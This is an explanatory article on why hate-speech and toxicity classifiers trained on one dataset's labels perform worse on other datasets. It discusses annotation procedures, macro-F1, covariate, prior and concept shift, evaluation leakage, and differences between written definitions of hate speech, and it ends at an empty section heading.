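# Why harm classifiers trained on one dataset's definition fail on another's

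## What a harm classifier learns and how its transfer is tested

A harm classifier is a model that assigns a text a label such as hateful, toxic, offensive, abusive or unsafe. Social media companies use these models to find posts to delete or send for human review, and developers of large language models use them to screen what users type and what the models produce. Nearly all of them come from supervised learning, in which people label thousands of texts and a training algorithm fits a model to reproduce the labels. Researchers then usually test the model on other labelled texts from the same dataset. It often does well on these but much worse on a second dataset with the same stated subject, such as hate speech.

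### From texts to labels

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) built the dataset for *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* in a fairly typical way. They searched Twitter for terms that internet users had reported as hate speech to the website Hatebase, and found 33,458 accounts. From the 85.4 million tweets on these accounts' timelines, they randomly sampled about 25,000 that contained at least one of the terms. Crowdsourced workers classified each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. The workers received a definition of hate speech (roughly, language that expresses hatred towards a group or is meant to derogate, humiliate or insult its members), a paragraph of explanation, and a warning that an offensive word does not by itself make a tweet hate speech. At least three workers judged each tweet, and the majority's choice became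 the label. Tweets without a majority got no label, which left 24,802 labelled tweets.

Majority-vote labels can hide a lot of disagreement. Workers labeled 5% of the tweets hate speech by majority vote, but only 1.3% unanimously. So for about three in four of the tweets labeled hate speech, at least one worker chose a different label.

Other teams turn votes into labels differently. Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (*Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, 2019) collected two votes per tweet for their dataset OLID and asked for a third only when the two differed, which happened about 40% of the time. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (*HateXplain*, 2020) collected three votes per post and set aside the 919 of 20,148 posts on which all three workers chose different classes. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (*Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive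 Behavior*, 2018) used five votes. For HatEval, a competition dataset on hatred of women and immigrants, Basile, Bosco and colleagues (*SemEval-2019 Task 5*, 2019) counted the crowd's majority as one vote and had two experts cast the other two, so the experts could overrule the crowd if they agreed with each other. Waseem and Hovy (*Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, 2016) labelled the tweets themselves and had one outside annotator review the result.

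Two other datasets label comments differently. In the Wikipedia toxic comments dataset, which Jigsaw released for a Kaggle competition, a comment can have several labels at once. Each label is 1 if a majority of annotators assigned it, according to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus, from *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020), gives each comment a score on a continuous scale, and users apply a threshold to get a yes or no.

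The rule for combining annotators' votes affects whose views the final labels reflect. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) examined eight labelling tasks in three datasets and found that in many of them the majority vote did not reflect all annotators' perspectives equally.

Training begins after these steps and uses only the final pairs of text and label, not the definition, the explanatory paragraph, the split of the votes or the discarded tweets. The training algorithm treats every tweet labelled "hate speech" as an example of hate speech, including one, found by Davidson and colleagues, that merely called curiosity a rude name. They suspect that the workers took Curiosity for a person.

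These are the English datasets that most of the research on transfer relies on:

| Dataset | Source of texts | Classes, in the original wording | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Twitter | racism / sexism / neither | The two authors, with one outside reviewer |
| Davidson and colleagues | Twitter | hate speech / offensive but not hate speech / neither | Crowd workers |
| Founta and colleagues | Twitter | abusive / hateful / normal / spam | Crowd workers |
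| OLID | Twitter | offensive / not offensive; offensive tweets also targeted insult / untargeted, and by target individual / group / other | Crowd workers |
| HatEval | Twitter | hateful / non-hateful; hateful tweets also individual / generic target and aggressive / non-aggressive | Crowd workers and two experts |
| Wikipedia/Kaggle toxic comments | Wikipedia talk pages | toxic, severe_toxic, obscene, threat, insult, identity_hate (several can apply) | Crowd workers |
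| HateXplain | Twitter and Gab | hateful / offensive / normal | Crowd workers |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Social media comments | a continuous score, cut into hate speech / not hate speech | Crowd workers |

### Written and operational definitions

Each dataset has two definitions of harm. The written definition is the one stated in the paper or annotation guidelines. The operational definition is what counts as harm in practice, and it is the only one a classifier can learn. It depends on the sampled texts, the instructions, the annotators and the rule that turns their votes into labels.

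Labels can depart from the written definition even when the annotators wrote it. Waseem and Hovy drew up eleven criteria, among them that a tweet uses a sexist or racial slur, attacks a minority, or negatively stereotypes one. They then marked as sexist the tweet "There just horrible #lemontarts #MKR", about the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*. Their reviewer did not find it sexist, and none of the eleven criteria clearly settles the question. Such mismatches are easier to find in crowdsourced labels. The written definition for the Measuring Hate Speech dataset covers dominant groups as well as disadvantaged ones, so an insult to men can be hate speech. *DEFVERIFY* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2024) found one comment calling men trash that was labelled as hate and two others that were not.

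It is less clear how common such slips are. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a recheck of HateXplain, limited to the 597 of 1,922 test posts where a new classifier disagreed with the label. Two researchers with a background in hate speech detection found 335 of these posts problematic, including some labeled "normal" that contained derogatory language about an identity group. They checked only disagreements, so 335 out of 597 is not the dataset's error rate, but by their judgment at least 17% of the whole test set is problematic. They were applying their own reading of hate speech, which is one more operational definition.

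Khurana and colleagues also tested whether trained models' behavior matches their datasets' definitions. They broke the written definitions of six datasets into parts: which groups can be targets, whether dominant groups count, how a text has to refer to the group, and what the text might incite. Then they trained classifiers on each dataset and ran them on HateCheck, a set of short, deliberately obvious test sentences. They expected at least 80% accuracy on whatever the definition covered, but most of the models fell short. Those trained on HateXplain mostly missed the hateful sentences, whether or not the definition covered them. Only one dataset yielded models that did well on most parts. Its annotators wrote many of the texts themselves under long guidelines, and some of its creators also created HateCheck.

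This is good evidence that a written definition is a poor guide to what a classifier will flag. It is weaker evidence about the labels, because HateCheck's sentences don't look much like real posts, and some of the failures may come from that unfamiliarity.

### Precision, recall and macro-F1

The usual scores all come from a table called a confusion matrix, which crosses the labels with the classifier's output. OLID's test set has 860 tweets, of which 240 have the label "offensive". The best classifier that Zampieri and colleagues trained, a convolutional neural network, had scores that correspond to this matrix:

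| | Output: offensive | Output: not offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Label: offensive | 151 | 89 |
| Label: not offensive | 43 | 577 |

Precision is the share of the classifier's "offensive" outputs that match the label, here 151 / (151 + 43) = 0.78. Recall is the share of tweets labeled "offensive" that the classifier flags, here 151 / (151 + 89) = 0.63. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.70. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two terms, so a classifier cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything or by flagging only the surest cases. F1 for the class "not offensive", calculated the same way, is 0.90. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the classes' F1 scores, (0.70 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.80.

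Accuracy, the share of all outputs that match the label, is 728 / 860 = 0.85. A program that outputs "not offensive" for every tweet would already reach 0.72 without finding any offensive tweets, because 72% of the tweets are not offensive. Its macro-F1 would be only 0.42, because its F1 on the offensive class is zero. Accuracy becomes more misleading as the harmful class gets rarer. If 5% of texts are hateful, a program that never flags anything is 95% accurate.

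Averages that weight each class by its size have the same weakness. Davidson and colleagues reported an overall F1 of 0.90 for their classifier, but precision of 0.44 and recall of 0.61 on hate speech, giving an F1 of 0.51 for that class. Hate speech was one of three classes, so macro-F1 could not exceed 0.84 even if the classifier were perfect on the other two. Basile and colleagues ranked HatEval entries by macro-F1 because they wanted a measure that does not depend on class size.

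### The cross-dataset test

*Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) points out that a classifier's score on test texts from its own dataset estimates future performance only if the training texts, the test texts and all future cases come from the same distribution. The cross-dataset test drops that assumption. A researcher trains a classifier on dataset A and scores it on the test texts of dataset B without further training. The score is usually lower than on dataset A's own test texts, sometimes much lower.

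Before running the test, the researcher needs a label mapping, a rule that converts one dataset's classes into the other's. The choice of mapping can greatly change the share of training data labelled hateful. Suppose a classifier is trained on Davidson's dataset, which has three classes, and tested on HatEval, which has two. By Khurana and colleagues' count, 5.8% of Davidson's tweets are hate speech and 77.4% are offensive. About one training tweet in seventeen is labelled hateful if "offensive" maps to "non-hateful", compared with about five in six if it maps to "hateful". A results table would list both versions as "Davidson to HatEval".

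Some researchers avoid the mapping. Khurana and colleagues counted only how many of B's hateful texts the classifier flagged as hate. This measures only recall, so a classifier that flagged every text would get a perfect score.

The simplest comparison is between an A-trained classifier's scores on A's and B's test texts. But a lower score on B may only mean that B is harder, with more sarcasm or noisier labels, in which case even a classifier trained on B would do poorly there. Comparing the A-trained classifier with a B-trained one, both on B's test texts, keeps the difficulty constant.

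### Three ways for two datasets to differ

Write x for a text and y for its label. A dataset is a sample from a joint distribution, which splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

The way texts are collected determines which texts occur, P(x). The instructions, annotators and voting rule determine how likely each label is for a given text, P(y|x).

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. Many of the sexist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's dataset came from viewers of *My Kitchen Rules*, and "kat", which matches a contestant's name, was among the character sequences their classifier associated most strongly with sexism. That clue doesn't help classify posts about refugees, even if everyone agrees which of those posts are hateful.

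Prior shift is a change in the base rate P(y), the share of texts labelled harmful, while the harmful texts and the harmless texts each look as they did before. In the factorization P(y) P(x|y), only the first factor changes. About 10% of the tweets that Basile and colleagues annotated for HatEval were hateful, but they over-represented hateful tweets in the released data, and the share in the English test set is 42%. Such a change alone affects a classifier's scores. The OLID classifier above finds 63% of offensive tweets and wrongly flags 7% of the others. At OLID's base rate of 28%, its precision is 0.78. With the same error rates and a base rate of 10%, its precision drops to 0.50.

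Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), in which the same text receives a different label. Khurana and colleagues give the example "white men are trash". It can count as hate speech under the written definition of Measuring Hate Speech, which includes dominant groups, but would not under Waseem and Hovy's criteria, which concern minorities.

Prior shift and concept shift are not fully separate, because a higher base rate also raises P(y|x), the probability of the harmful label, for a borderline text. A practical way to tell them apart is to imagine sending the same text through both annotation procedures. If the labels would differ, that is concept shift. A gap in base rates can come from either kind of shift. For example, Davidson and colleagues attributed the difference between their 5% rate of hate speech and the 11.6% in a similar Twitter study mainly to their stricter criteria, which would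 make it concept shift.

Real pairs of datasets tend to differ in all three ways at once, and a cross-dataset score doesn't separate their effects, even though they need different fixes. A developer can address covariate shift by collecting texts from more places and labeling them by the same procedure. Moving the threshold at which the classifier flags a text can be enough to correct for prior shift.

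More training data from A cannot fix concept shift. As A's training set grows, a good classifier's output for each text approaches the label that A's procedure makes most likely. Where B's procedure makes the opposite label most likely, that output is wrong by B's standard, and more data from A only makes the error more consistent. The classifier's score on B is limited by the label overlap, which is the share of harmful labels that the two definitions have in common. Exceeding that limit requires information about B's labels, which A's data does not contain.

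## How large the drop is and which way it runs

Researchers started measuring the drop systematically in 2018, when Karan and Šnajder tested simple classifiers across nine datasets in *Cross-Domain Detection of Abusive Language Online*. They found that the classifiers did not generalise to datasets outside their training data. Later experiments with stronger models had results ranging from almost no loss to scores below those of a program that never flags anything.

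### The first Twitter tests

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, rebuilt the hate speech classifiers from four earlier papers. They used three sets of tweets: Davidson's, with "offensive" tweets counted as non-hateful; Waseem and Hovy's, with racism and sexism merged into one hateful class; and a small set about refugees and Muslims. Their fourth dataset was Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks.

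They first trained every two-class design on every dataset and tested it on the same dataset. The choice of design made little difference. On Waseem and Hovy's tweets, macro-F1 ranged only from 0.78 to 0.83, and plain logistic regression reached 0.82.

Classifiers trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets or on the refugee tweets lost between 0.31 and 0.55 in macro-F1 when tested on the other Twitter sets. The classifier trained on Davidson's tweets lost only 0.19 and 0.22, but it had scored only 0.70 on Davidson's tweets. On Waseem and Hovy's tweets it scored 0.48, which is 0.35 lower than a classifier of the same design trained on those tweets.

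The 55-point loss occurred when a classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets was tested on Davidson's, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.28. A program that never flagged anything would score about 0.49 on Davidson's tweets. The label mapping explains much of the loss, because it counts flagging an offensive but not hateful tweet as an error. The classifier flagged 77% of the tweets that Davidson's annotators had put in that category.

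The classifier trained on the refugee tweets correctly left 89% of the same offensive tweets unflagged, but only by accident. Its vocabulary was so small that it replaced, on average, over 40% of the words in each tweet with a single "unknown word" symbol, which it associated with the non-hateful class.

On the Wikipedia comments the Twitter classifiers scored between 0.11 and 0.23. Flagging every comment as an attack would score about 0.11.

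Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019), in *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, repeated the exercise with BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text. They fine-tuned it, meaning that they trained it further, on each of four Twitter datasets. Their mapping was broader than Gröndahl's: hateful, offensive and abusive tweets all counted as abusive. These are the macro-F1 scores, with the share of abusive tweets in each training set:

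| Trained on | Abusive share | Tested on Waseem and Hovy | Tested on Davidson | Tested on Founta | Tested on OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 26% | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Davidson | 77% | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Founta | 32% | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| OLID | 33% | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Yin and Zubiaga summarise these results as drops of 2 to 30 points, but the full range is wider. Along each row, which shows one classifier's scores on different test sets, the change runs from a loss of 35 points (Waseem and Hovy to Davidson) to a gain of 14 (OLID to Founta). The gain only means that Founta's test tweets are easy, since a classifier trained on Founta scores slightly higher on them than the OLID classifier does. Each column keeps the difficulty constant by comparing classifiers on the same test set. There, every classifier trained on another dataset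 scores lower than the one trained on the target dataset, by 2 to 41 points and by 18 on average.

The results in the top row are probably worse than they would have been with the full dataset. By 2019, users and Twitter had removed many of the tweets in Waseem and Hovy's dataset, and Swamy and colleagues could retrieve only 17 of the 1,972 labelled racist. Their first classifier therefore learned almost only about sexism.

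These experiments all change topic, annotators, guidelines and class scheme at once. Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz (2022), in *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer*, changed only the topic. They collected 20,000 tweets in English and 20,000 in Turkish on each of five topics (religion, gender, race, politics and sports), and a pool of 20 students labelled them under one set of guidelines. In English, a classifier trained on one topic and tested on another scored, on average, 96% as high as one trained on the target topic, a loss of roughly 3 points. In Turkish, it scored 92% as high, a loss of roughly 6 points.

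The English figure may understate the loss on hate speech. Toraman and colleagues weighted F1 by class size, and only 7% of their English tweets are hateful, so even a serious loss on that class would barely lower the score. In Turkish, 28% are hateful, and the loss is still small. A new topic alone seems to reduce performance far less than a new dataset does.

### Two flaws that inflated the starting score

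A drop can also look large because the classifier's score on its original dataset was too high. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, reran the code of two classifiers with published F1 scores of 93% and 94% on Waseem and Hovy's tweets. They reproduced both scores but found that in both programs information about the test tweets had leaked into training.

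The first classifier, by Badjatiya and colleagues, works in two stages. In the first, a neural network trains on labelled tweets and learns a vector (a list of numbers) for each word. In the second, another model takes the average of the vectors for a tweet's words and classifies the tweet as racist, sexist or neither. Badjatiya and colleagues separated training tweets from test tweets only in the second stage, so the first stage had already trained on the test tweets and their labels.

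Suppose a hashtag occurs only in three test tweets, all labelled sexist. Stage one moves the hashtag's vector towards the vectors of other words common in sexist tweets. In stage two, the average word vectors of these three tweets lie close to those of sexist training tweets, so the second model classifies them correctly. The labels of the test tweets have reached the model through the word vectors. When Arango and colleagues restricted stage one to the training tweets, macro-F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.73, and recall on sexist tweets fell from 88% to 48%.

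The second flaw concerns oversampling, a common remedy for rare classes that duplicates the rare examples. Agrawal and Awekar put three copies of each hateful tweet into the dataset before splitting it for cross-validation. Cross-validation trains a model on part of the data, tests it on the rest, and repeats this with different parts. Copies of the same tweet could therefore end up in both the training and test data.

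Oversampling before the data was split left three copies of each hateful tweet. The test set holds 15% of the data, so a hateful tweet in it has no copy in the training set only if both other copies also landed in the test set, a chance of 0.15 × 0.15, or about 2%. A program that memorised the training tweets and flagged only exact repeats would therefore find about 98% of the hateful test tweets. Arango and colleagues put the recall of such a program at only 38%, but that figure is the chance that a hateful tweet has copies in both sets, so it understates the leak. Oversampling after the split instead lowered macro-F1 from 0.94 to 0.80.

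They then trained both classifiers on all of Waseem and Hovy's tweets and tested them on HatEval. Both scored 0.47 and found only about 13% of the hateful tweets. Measured from the flawed scores, the drops are 46 and 47 points. Measured from the corrected ones they are 26 and 32, so between a third and almost half of the apparent drop came from the flawed home scores. (The comparison is rough, because the home test had three classes and HatEval has two.)

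Even the corrected scores were inflated. Two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets that Arango and colleagues could retrieve, so a classifier could score well by learning those users' habits. When no user appeared in both the training and test sets, the two classifiers scored 0.44 and 0.35 on Waseem and Hovy's own dataset. That is no better than they scored on HatEval, so for this dataset, testing on new users lowered performance as much as testing on a new dataset.

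### Why A to B differs from B to A

In the table of BERT scores, swapping the training and test datasets changes the size of the drop. A classifier trained on Davidson and tested on Founta scores 0.92, which is 0.02 lower than one trained on Founta. A classifier trained on Founta and tested on Davidson scores 0.76, which is 0.18 lower than one trained on Davidson.

Different definitions alone cannot make the drop larger in one direction than the other. If two annotation procedures, A and B, labelled the same texts, a perfect classifier for A would get the same F1 on B's labels as a perfect classifier for B would get on A's, with only precision and recall swapped. The drop differs by direction because each classifier is tested on the other dataset's texts, and because one training set can contain distinctions that the other lacks.

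Swamy and colleagues ran a classifier trained on OLID on all of Founta's and Davidson's datasets. In Founta's, it flagged 97% of the abusive tweets and only 9% of the normal ones, so even a classifier trained on another dataset can easily tell those two classes apart. In Davidson's, it flagged 31% of the tweets labelled "neither". Every tweet in Davidson's dataset, including the harmless ones, contains a term from the Hatebase list, so a classifier trained there learns from thousands of examples of such terms in harmless use. A classifier trained on Founta's dataset probably has fewer such examples to learn from, so it may have trouble with Davidson's harmless tweets. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it is consistent with these results.

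The breadth of the category also affects how well a classifier transfers. Fortuna, Soler Company and Wanner (2021) compared nine datasets and four types of model in *How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models generalize...* and found that toxicity and offensiveness transfer better than hate speech. This is probably because swear words and insults are much the same wherever people write, while the vocabulary of hate speech depends on which group is the target and what people say about it.

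Gröndahl and colleagues found that inserting a swear word into "I love you" raised its score from 0.02 to 0.77 on Perspective, Google's tool for rating the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. A classifier that relies on swear words will agree with the labels in many offensive-language datasets, because their annotators also tended to mark swearing, but it will miss hostility in polite words. The OLID classifier flagged 87% of the tweets labelled offensive in Davidson's dataset and 84% of those labelled hate speech, but only 43% of the tweets that Waseem and Hovy had labelled sexist. Good transfer between offensive-language datasets is therefore weak evidence that a classifier can find hate.

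### Newer models and other languages

The largest recent test is *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026), by Bokaei, Magdy and Webber. They took one hate speech dataset in each of 14 languages, trained a classifier on each, and tested every classifier on all 14. Their main model was Meta's LLaMA-3-8B, and they repeated the experiment with two generations of Google's Gemma. Each language's dataset has its own annotators, guidelines and sources, so the tests cross datasets as well as languages. They set the share of hateful texts to about half in most of the datasets, which removes most of the prior shift.

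Gemma-4 scored higher than Gemma-3 but did not close the gap between languages. Averaged over all languages, Gemma-3 scored 0.82 on the language of its training data and 0.51 on the others, while Gemma-4 scored 0.88 and 0.55. The gap went from 32 points to 33. Random guessing would score about 0.50 on a test set that is half hateful.

Bokaei and colleagues also prompted the instruction-following version of Gemma-4 to detect hate speech without training it on their datasets. It averaged 0.65 across the 14 tests, 10 points more than the Gemma-4 classifiers averaged outside their training language. The comparison is inexact because the two versions of the model differ, but it suggests that training on one dataset can make a model worse at detecting hate speech elsewhere by overriding what it had already learned about hate speech in general.

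Individual results vary widely around the averages. With Gemma-4, the classifier trained on Urdu scored 0.84 on Hindi, as high as the one trained on Hindi, but the classifier trained on Bengali scored 0.35 on French. Across language pairs, similarity in grammar and descent best predicted LLaMA's transfer scores (rank correlation 0.46), followed by overlap in the years of collection (0.35). A difference in the number of hateful training examples was weakly and negatively correlated with the scores (−0.19).

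None of these three measures can explain asymmetry, because each has the same value in both directions. Some asymmetries are large. Gemma-4 trained on Arabic scored 0.81 on Indonesian, only 3 points below the Indonesian classifier. Trained on Indonesian, it scored 0.53 on Arabic, 40 points below the Arabic classifier. Both training sets have about 9,000 tweets, half of them hateful, so neither size nor base rate can explain the difference. Transfer between Indonesian and Malay is also better in one direction, and Bokaei and colleagues suggest the small Malay dataset as the reason. They have no comparable explanation for the Arabic case.

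They also read individual texts to see what transferred. Open slurs and death wishes often did, even between distant languages. For example, a classifier trained on Persian recognised a French post that told a "filthy race" to die. Irony and historical allusion mostly did not transfer. A classifier trained on Spanish missed a Chinese post that disparaged women by alluding to an eighth-century emperor's downfall. They chose the examples by hand, so they treat these observations as a source of hypotheses.

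The gap in accuracy between explicit and implicit hate also appears within a single language. Tisha, Tabassum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, merged several Bangla datasets into one of about 120,000 posts and trained six classifiers on it. The best, BanglaBERT, was pretrained on Bangla text. It reached 91.4% accuracy on held-out posts from the merged data but 75.3% on about 200 newly labelled posts from Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Its accuracy was 88.2% on explicit hate and 63.4% on implicit hate, such as sarcastic praise followed by a laughing emoji.

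The new test set had only 60 implicit posts, so the last figure could easily be 10 points off. Tisha and colleagues deliberately included a lot of sarcasm and emojis. If they had collected mostly explicit hate, the drop might have been about 3 points instead of 16. The experiment is better evidence of what kind of text causes the drop than of how large the drop would be on ordinary Bangla posts.

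It does offer some evidence that a better encoder, the part of a model that turns text into numbers, can help. Three of the other classifiers used fastText, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context. They lost 19 to 22 points on the new posts, while BanglaBERT lost 16.

BERT's losses in 2019 were mostly smaller than those of the 2018 models, but the label mapping changed at the same time. On Davidson's tweets, the classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy scored 0.28 when flagging an offensive tweet counted as an error and 0.53 when it counted as correct. BERT may account for some of that difference, but there is no way to tell how much. Newer encoders have raised scores both on the dataset they were trained on and on other datasets. Only the Bangla result suggests that they have narrowed the gap between the two, and only by a few points.

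### Which datasets transfer best

The early studies differ on what makes a good training set. Swamy and colleagues concluded that datasets with a larger share of abusive posts transfer better, at least to dissimilar datasets, citing Karan and Šnajder, whose two best training sets were 57% and 63% abusive. Wiegand and colleagues (2019) got the best transfer from Founta and the Wikipedia comments, which had the smallest shares of abuse among their datasets, and attributed this to explicit abuse and less biased sampling. Caselli and colleagues (2020) found that a classifier trained on their own new dataset did better on HatEval's test set than one trained on HatEval, and attributed this to careful annotation and size. Yin and Zubiaga reviewed all of these studies and found the results too inconsistent to identify which property matters most.

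The evidence that a higher share of abuse in the training data reduces the drop is weak. In the BERT table, it comes from one dataset, Davidson's, whose classifier scores on average 10 points below classifiers trained on the dataset being tested. The other three training sets have similar shares of abuse, from 26% to 33%, but their average shortfalls range from 16 points (Founta and OLID) to 31 (Waseem and Hovy). Davidson's share is high only because the mapping counts offensive tweets as abusive.

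A high share of abuse in the training data may also improve results on another dataset simply by making a classifier flag more posts. Arango and colleagues changed Waseem and Hovy's dataset by limiting the number of tweets from any one user and adding hateful tweets from Davidson's dataset. They wanted to spread the tweets more evenly across users, but the share of hateful tweets also rose, from 32% to 42%. On HatEval, F1 for the hateful class rose from about 0.21 to 0.53 for one classifier and 0.62 for the other. Flagging every tweet in HatEval would give an F1 of 0.59 for that class. Macro-F1, which also counts the harmless class, rose only from 0.47 to 0.52 and 0.54. The classifier with the better scores found 87% of the hateful tweets but also flagged two out of three harmless ones.

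Later work gives explicitness better support. Both the 14-language study and the Bangla study found that detection of open hate holds up much better than detection of indirect hate when the dataset changes. But explicitness may describe the test sets as much as the training sets. In the BERT table, classifiers trained on either Founta or OLID do well on the other, and Swamy and colleagues found a reason for this when they searched Founta's dataset for the terms Zampieri and colleagues had used to collect OLID and got about 6,600 hits.

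## How written definitions of harm differ

Even a perfect classifier would lose some of its score on a second dataset if the two datasets' creators counted different things as harm.

### The parts of a definition

Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, drew on law and social science to list five things that a definition of hate speech should settle. They then checked which of the five the definitions of 20 English datasets specify:

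| What a definition should settle | Main options | Datasets that specify it |
|---|---|---|
| Target groups | Which characteristics count, such as race, religion, gender or disability | 18 of 20 |
| Dominant groups | They count, do not count, or count only for severe attacks | 5 of 20 |
| Speaker | Whether it matters that the speaker belongs to the group, or is a politician or an artist | 0 of 20 |
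| Reference to the group | A slur, a stereotype, or the group's name or another characteristic | 6 of 20 |
| Possible consequences | Incitement to violence, hatred or discrimination, or an insult to the group | 13 of 20 |

Most of the datasets name their target groups, but the lists differ. HatEval covers only women and immigrants, Founta's list includes disability, and the Gab Hate Corpus, a set of posts from the social network Gab, adds political identification. Similarly, speakers of a language can be a protected group under Belgian law but not under Dutch law. Definitions can also differ on whether an attack on a religion is an attack on its members. Dutch law protects the members but largely permits negative statements about the religion itself, while Waseem and Hovy's criteria count a tweet as offensive if it supports the hashtag #BanIslam.

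A dominant group is one that a society's institutions generally favour, such as men or white people in Western countries. A definition of harm can treat attacks on such a group like any others, exclude them, or include only the worst, such as calls for violence. Three quarters of the definitions do not specify how to treat these attacks.

Hate speech differs from other abuse in being linked to a protected group. "They should lock you up!" is threatening, but Khurana and colleagues would not call it hate speech, even if the person addressed belongs to a protected group. They would if it ended with a slur for that group. The link can also be indirect. After a train accident, someone posted that they would like to know whether the drivers had certain names, all stereotypical of one group, and added a hashtag about refugees. This post is hate speech under a definition that accepts stereotypes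 as evidence, but not under one that requires a slur.

Definitions also differ on whether an insult is enough or the text has to incite something. Davidson and colleagues included insults because they thought a definition limited to threats and incitement would exclude a large proportion of hate speech. Khurana and colleagues based their instructions for annotators on Dutch criminal law. Under these instructions, incitement to hatred counted for every group on the list, including groups defined by gender, but insults to a group defined only by gender did not, so an insult to Muslims would be hate speech and the same insult to women would not.

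Intent is harder to apply. The Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset's definition requires intentional abuse, and Davidson's mentions language "intended to be derogatory". But *xList-Hate* (2026) points out that people usually can't observe intent directly, so practical definitions rely on whether a reader would reasonably take the text to endorse hostility. Annotators who agree on the definition can still disagree about what the writer meant.

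Exceptions matter most for texts that contain hateful words without endorsing them. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) compares the exceptions in four datasets' definitions. HateCheck exempts counter-speech (replies that quote or mention hate in order to oppose it), negated hate, and slurs that a group has reclaimed. The Dynamically Generated dataset exempts texts that report or reject hate. Davidson exempts some uses of slurs within a group and in quoted lyrics, while Measuring Hate Speech states no exceptions.

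The exception for reclaimed slurs is especially hard to learn because it depends on who is speaking. The same words can be friendly from a member of the group and hateful from someone else, and none of the 20 datasets' definitions mentions the speaker. A classifier that receives only the text can only guess the speaker's identity from the other words. The exception also transfers poorly to other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which adapts HateCheck to ten languages, leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalent.

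*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) divides definitions more finely, into 14 elements. *xList-Hate* compared the definitions of international organisations and online platforms and found that all of them require a protected target and hostile content. An open call for violence against a religious minority is hate speech under nearly all of them. They differ on milder, indirect or quoted material, and on attacks against groups that only some definitions protect.

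### Borrowed definitions

*Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (Korre, Muti and colleagues, 2024) presents the largest collection of hate speech definitions, 493 from more than 100 cultures. Three annotators recorded which components each definition contains, grouped under target, intent and act. They counted a component as present only if the word or a derivative appeared, so "harmful" counts for "harm" but "hurtful" does not. This rule makes the coding more consistent, but two definitions with the same meaning can be coded differently.

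The collection is less varied than its size suggests, because more than half of it, 278 definitions, consists of nine technology companies' policies, each translated into different languages. Another 116 definitions come from laws, and the rest come from Wikipedia, dictionaries and research papers. Totals across the collection therefore mostly reflect what a few companies wrote.

Gender and sexual orientation are among the five most common components of definitions in research papers, but not in laws, where the top five are race, religion, hate, nationality and ethnicity. Seventeen of 30 papers took their definition from another paper, a law or a platform's policy.

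One dataset of tweets in Levantine Arabic uses a definition, taken from an encyclopedia of the American constitution, that lists gender and sexual orientation among the protected characteristics. Korre and colleagues compared it with laws in Syria, Jordan and Israel, where people speak this variety of Arabic, and found neither characteristic in any of them. Researchers may have good reasons to protect more groups than the local law does, but annotators who grew up with narrower rules may not apply the borrowed definition as written. HatEval's general definition has almost the same wording, but that does not guarantee that the two datasets' labels mean the same thing.

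### One insult under six definitions

Suppose someone posts that white people are stupid, or that men are. The post names the group, insults it and does not call for anything. In *DEFVERIFY*, Khurana and colleagues used four of the five criteria to code the definitions of six datasets, leaving out the speaker. Two of their entries decide this case:

| Dataset | Men and white people as targets | Insult to a group | Result for this post |
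|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Excluded | Included | Excluded |
| Dynamically Generated | Excluded | Included | Excluded |
| Davidson | Unstated | Included | Unstated |
| Founta | Unstated | Included | Unstated |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Included | Unstated | Target included, insult unstated |
| HateXplain | Included | Unstated | Target included, insult unstated |

Two definitions rule the post out and none clearly rules it in. For the other four datasets, the annotators had to decide for themselves.

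Coding the definitions also involves judgement. HateXplain never states that attacks on dominant groups count as hate speech. Khurana and colleagues inferred this from a list of target groups that includes men, heterosexual people and Caucasians. Paschalides and colleagues could not find a verifiable definition of hate speech for HateXplain, so they used Davidson's, which includes insults. They summarise Measuring Hate Speech's definition as hostile or malicious language, driven by prejudice, about someone's innate characteristics. An insult to white people would probably count under that summary.

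Labels give some idea of how annotators fill such gaps. Bigoulaeva, Hangya and colleagues (2022) collected similar sentences with different labels. In Davidson's dataset, a tweet that calls Dutch farmers "white trash" is labeled "hate", but in a dataset of posts from the white nationalist forum Stormfront, a post about "stupid white women" who watch Oprah Winfrey is not. In one of their pairs about foreigners, a sentence telling Mexicans that they have enough space in their own countries is labeled hateful in the Stormfront dataset, but "We don't want any Russians here!" is not labeled hateful in a German one.

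These pairs suggest that the definitions caused the difference in labels, but they don't show it, because the sentences in each pair differ in more than their dataset. For instance, "white trash" is a fixed term of abuse, and the other post may be aimed only at some women. Showing that the definitions were the cause would require both groups of annotators to label the same sentences.

### What a difference in definition costs

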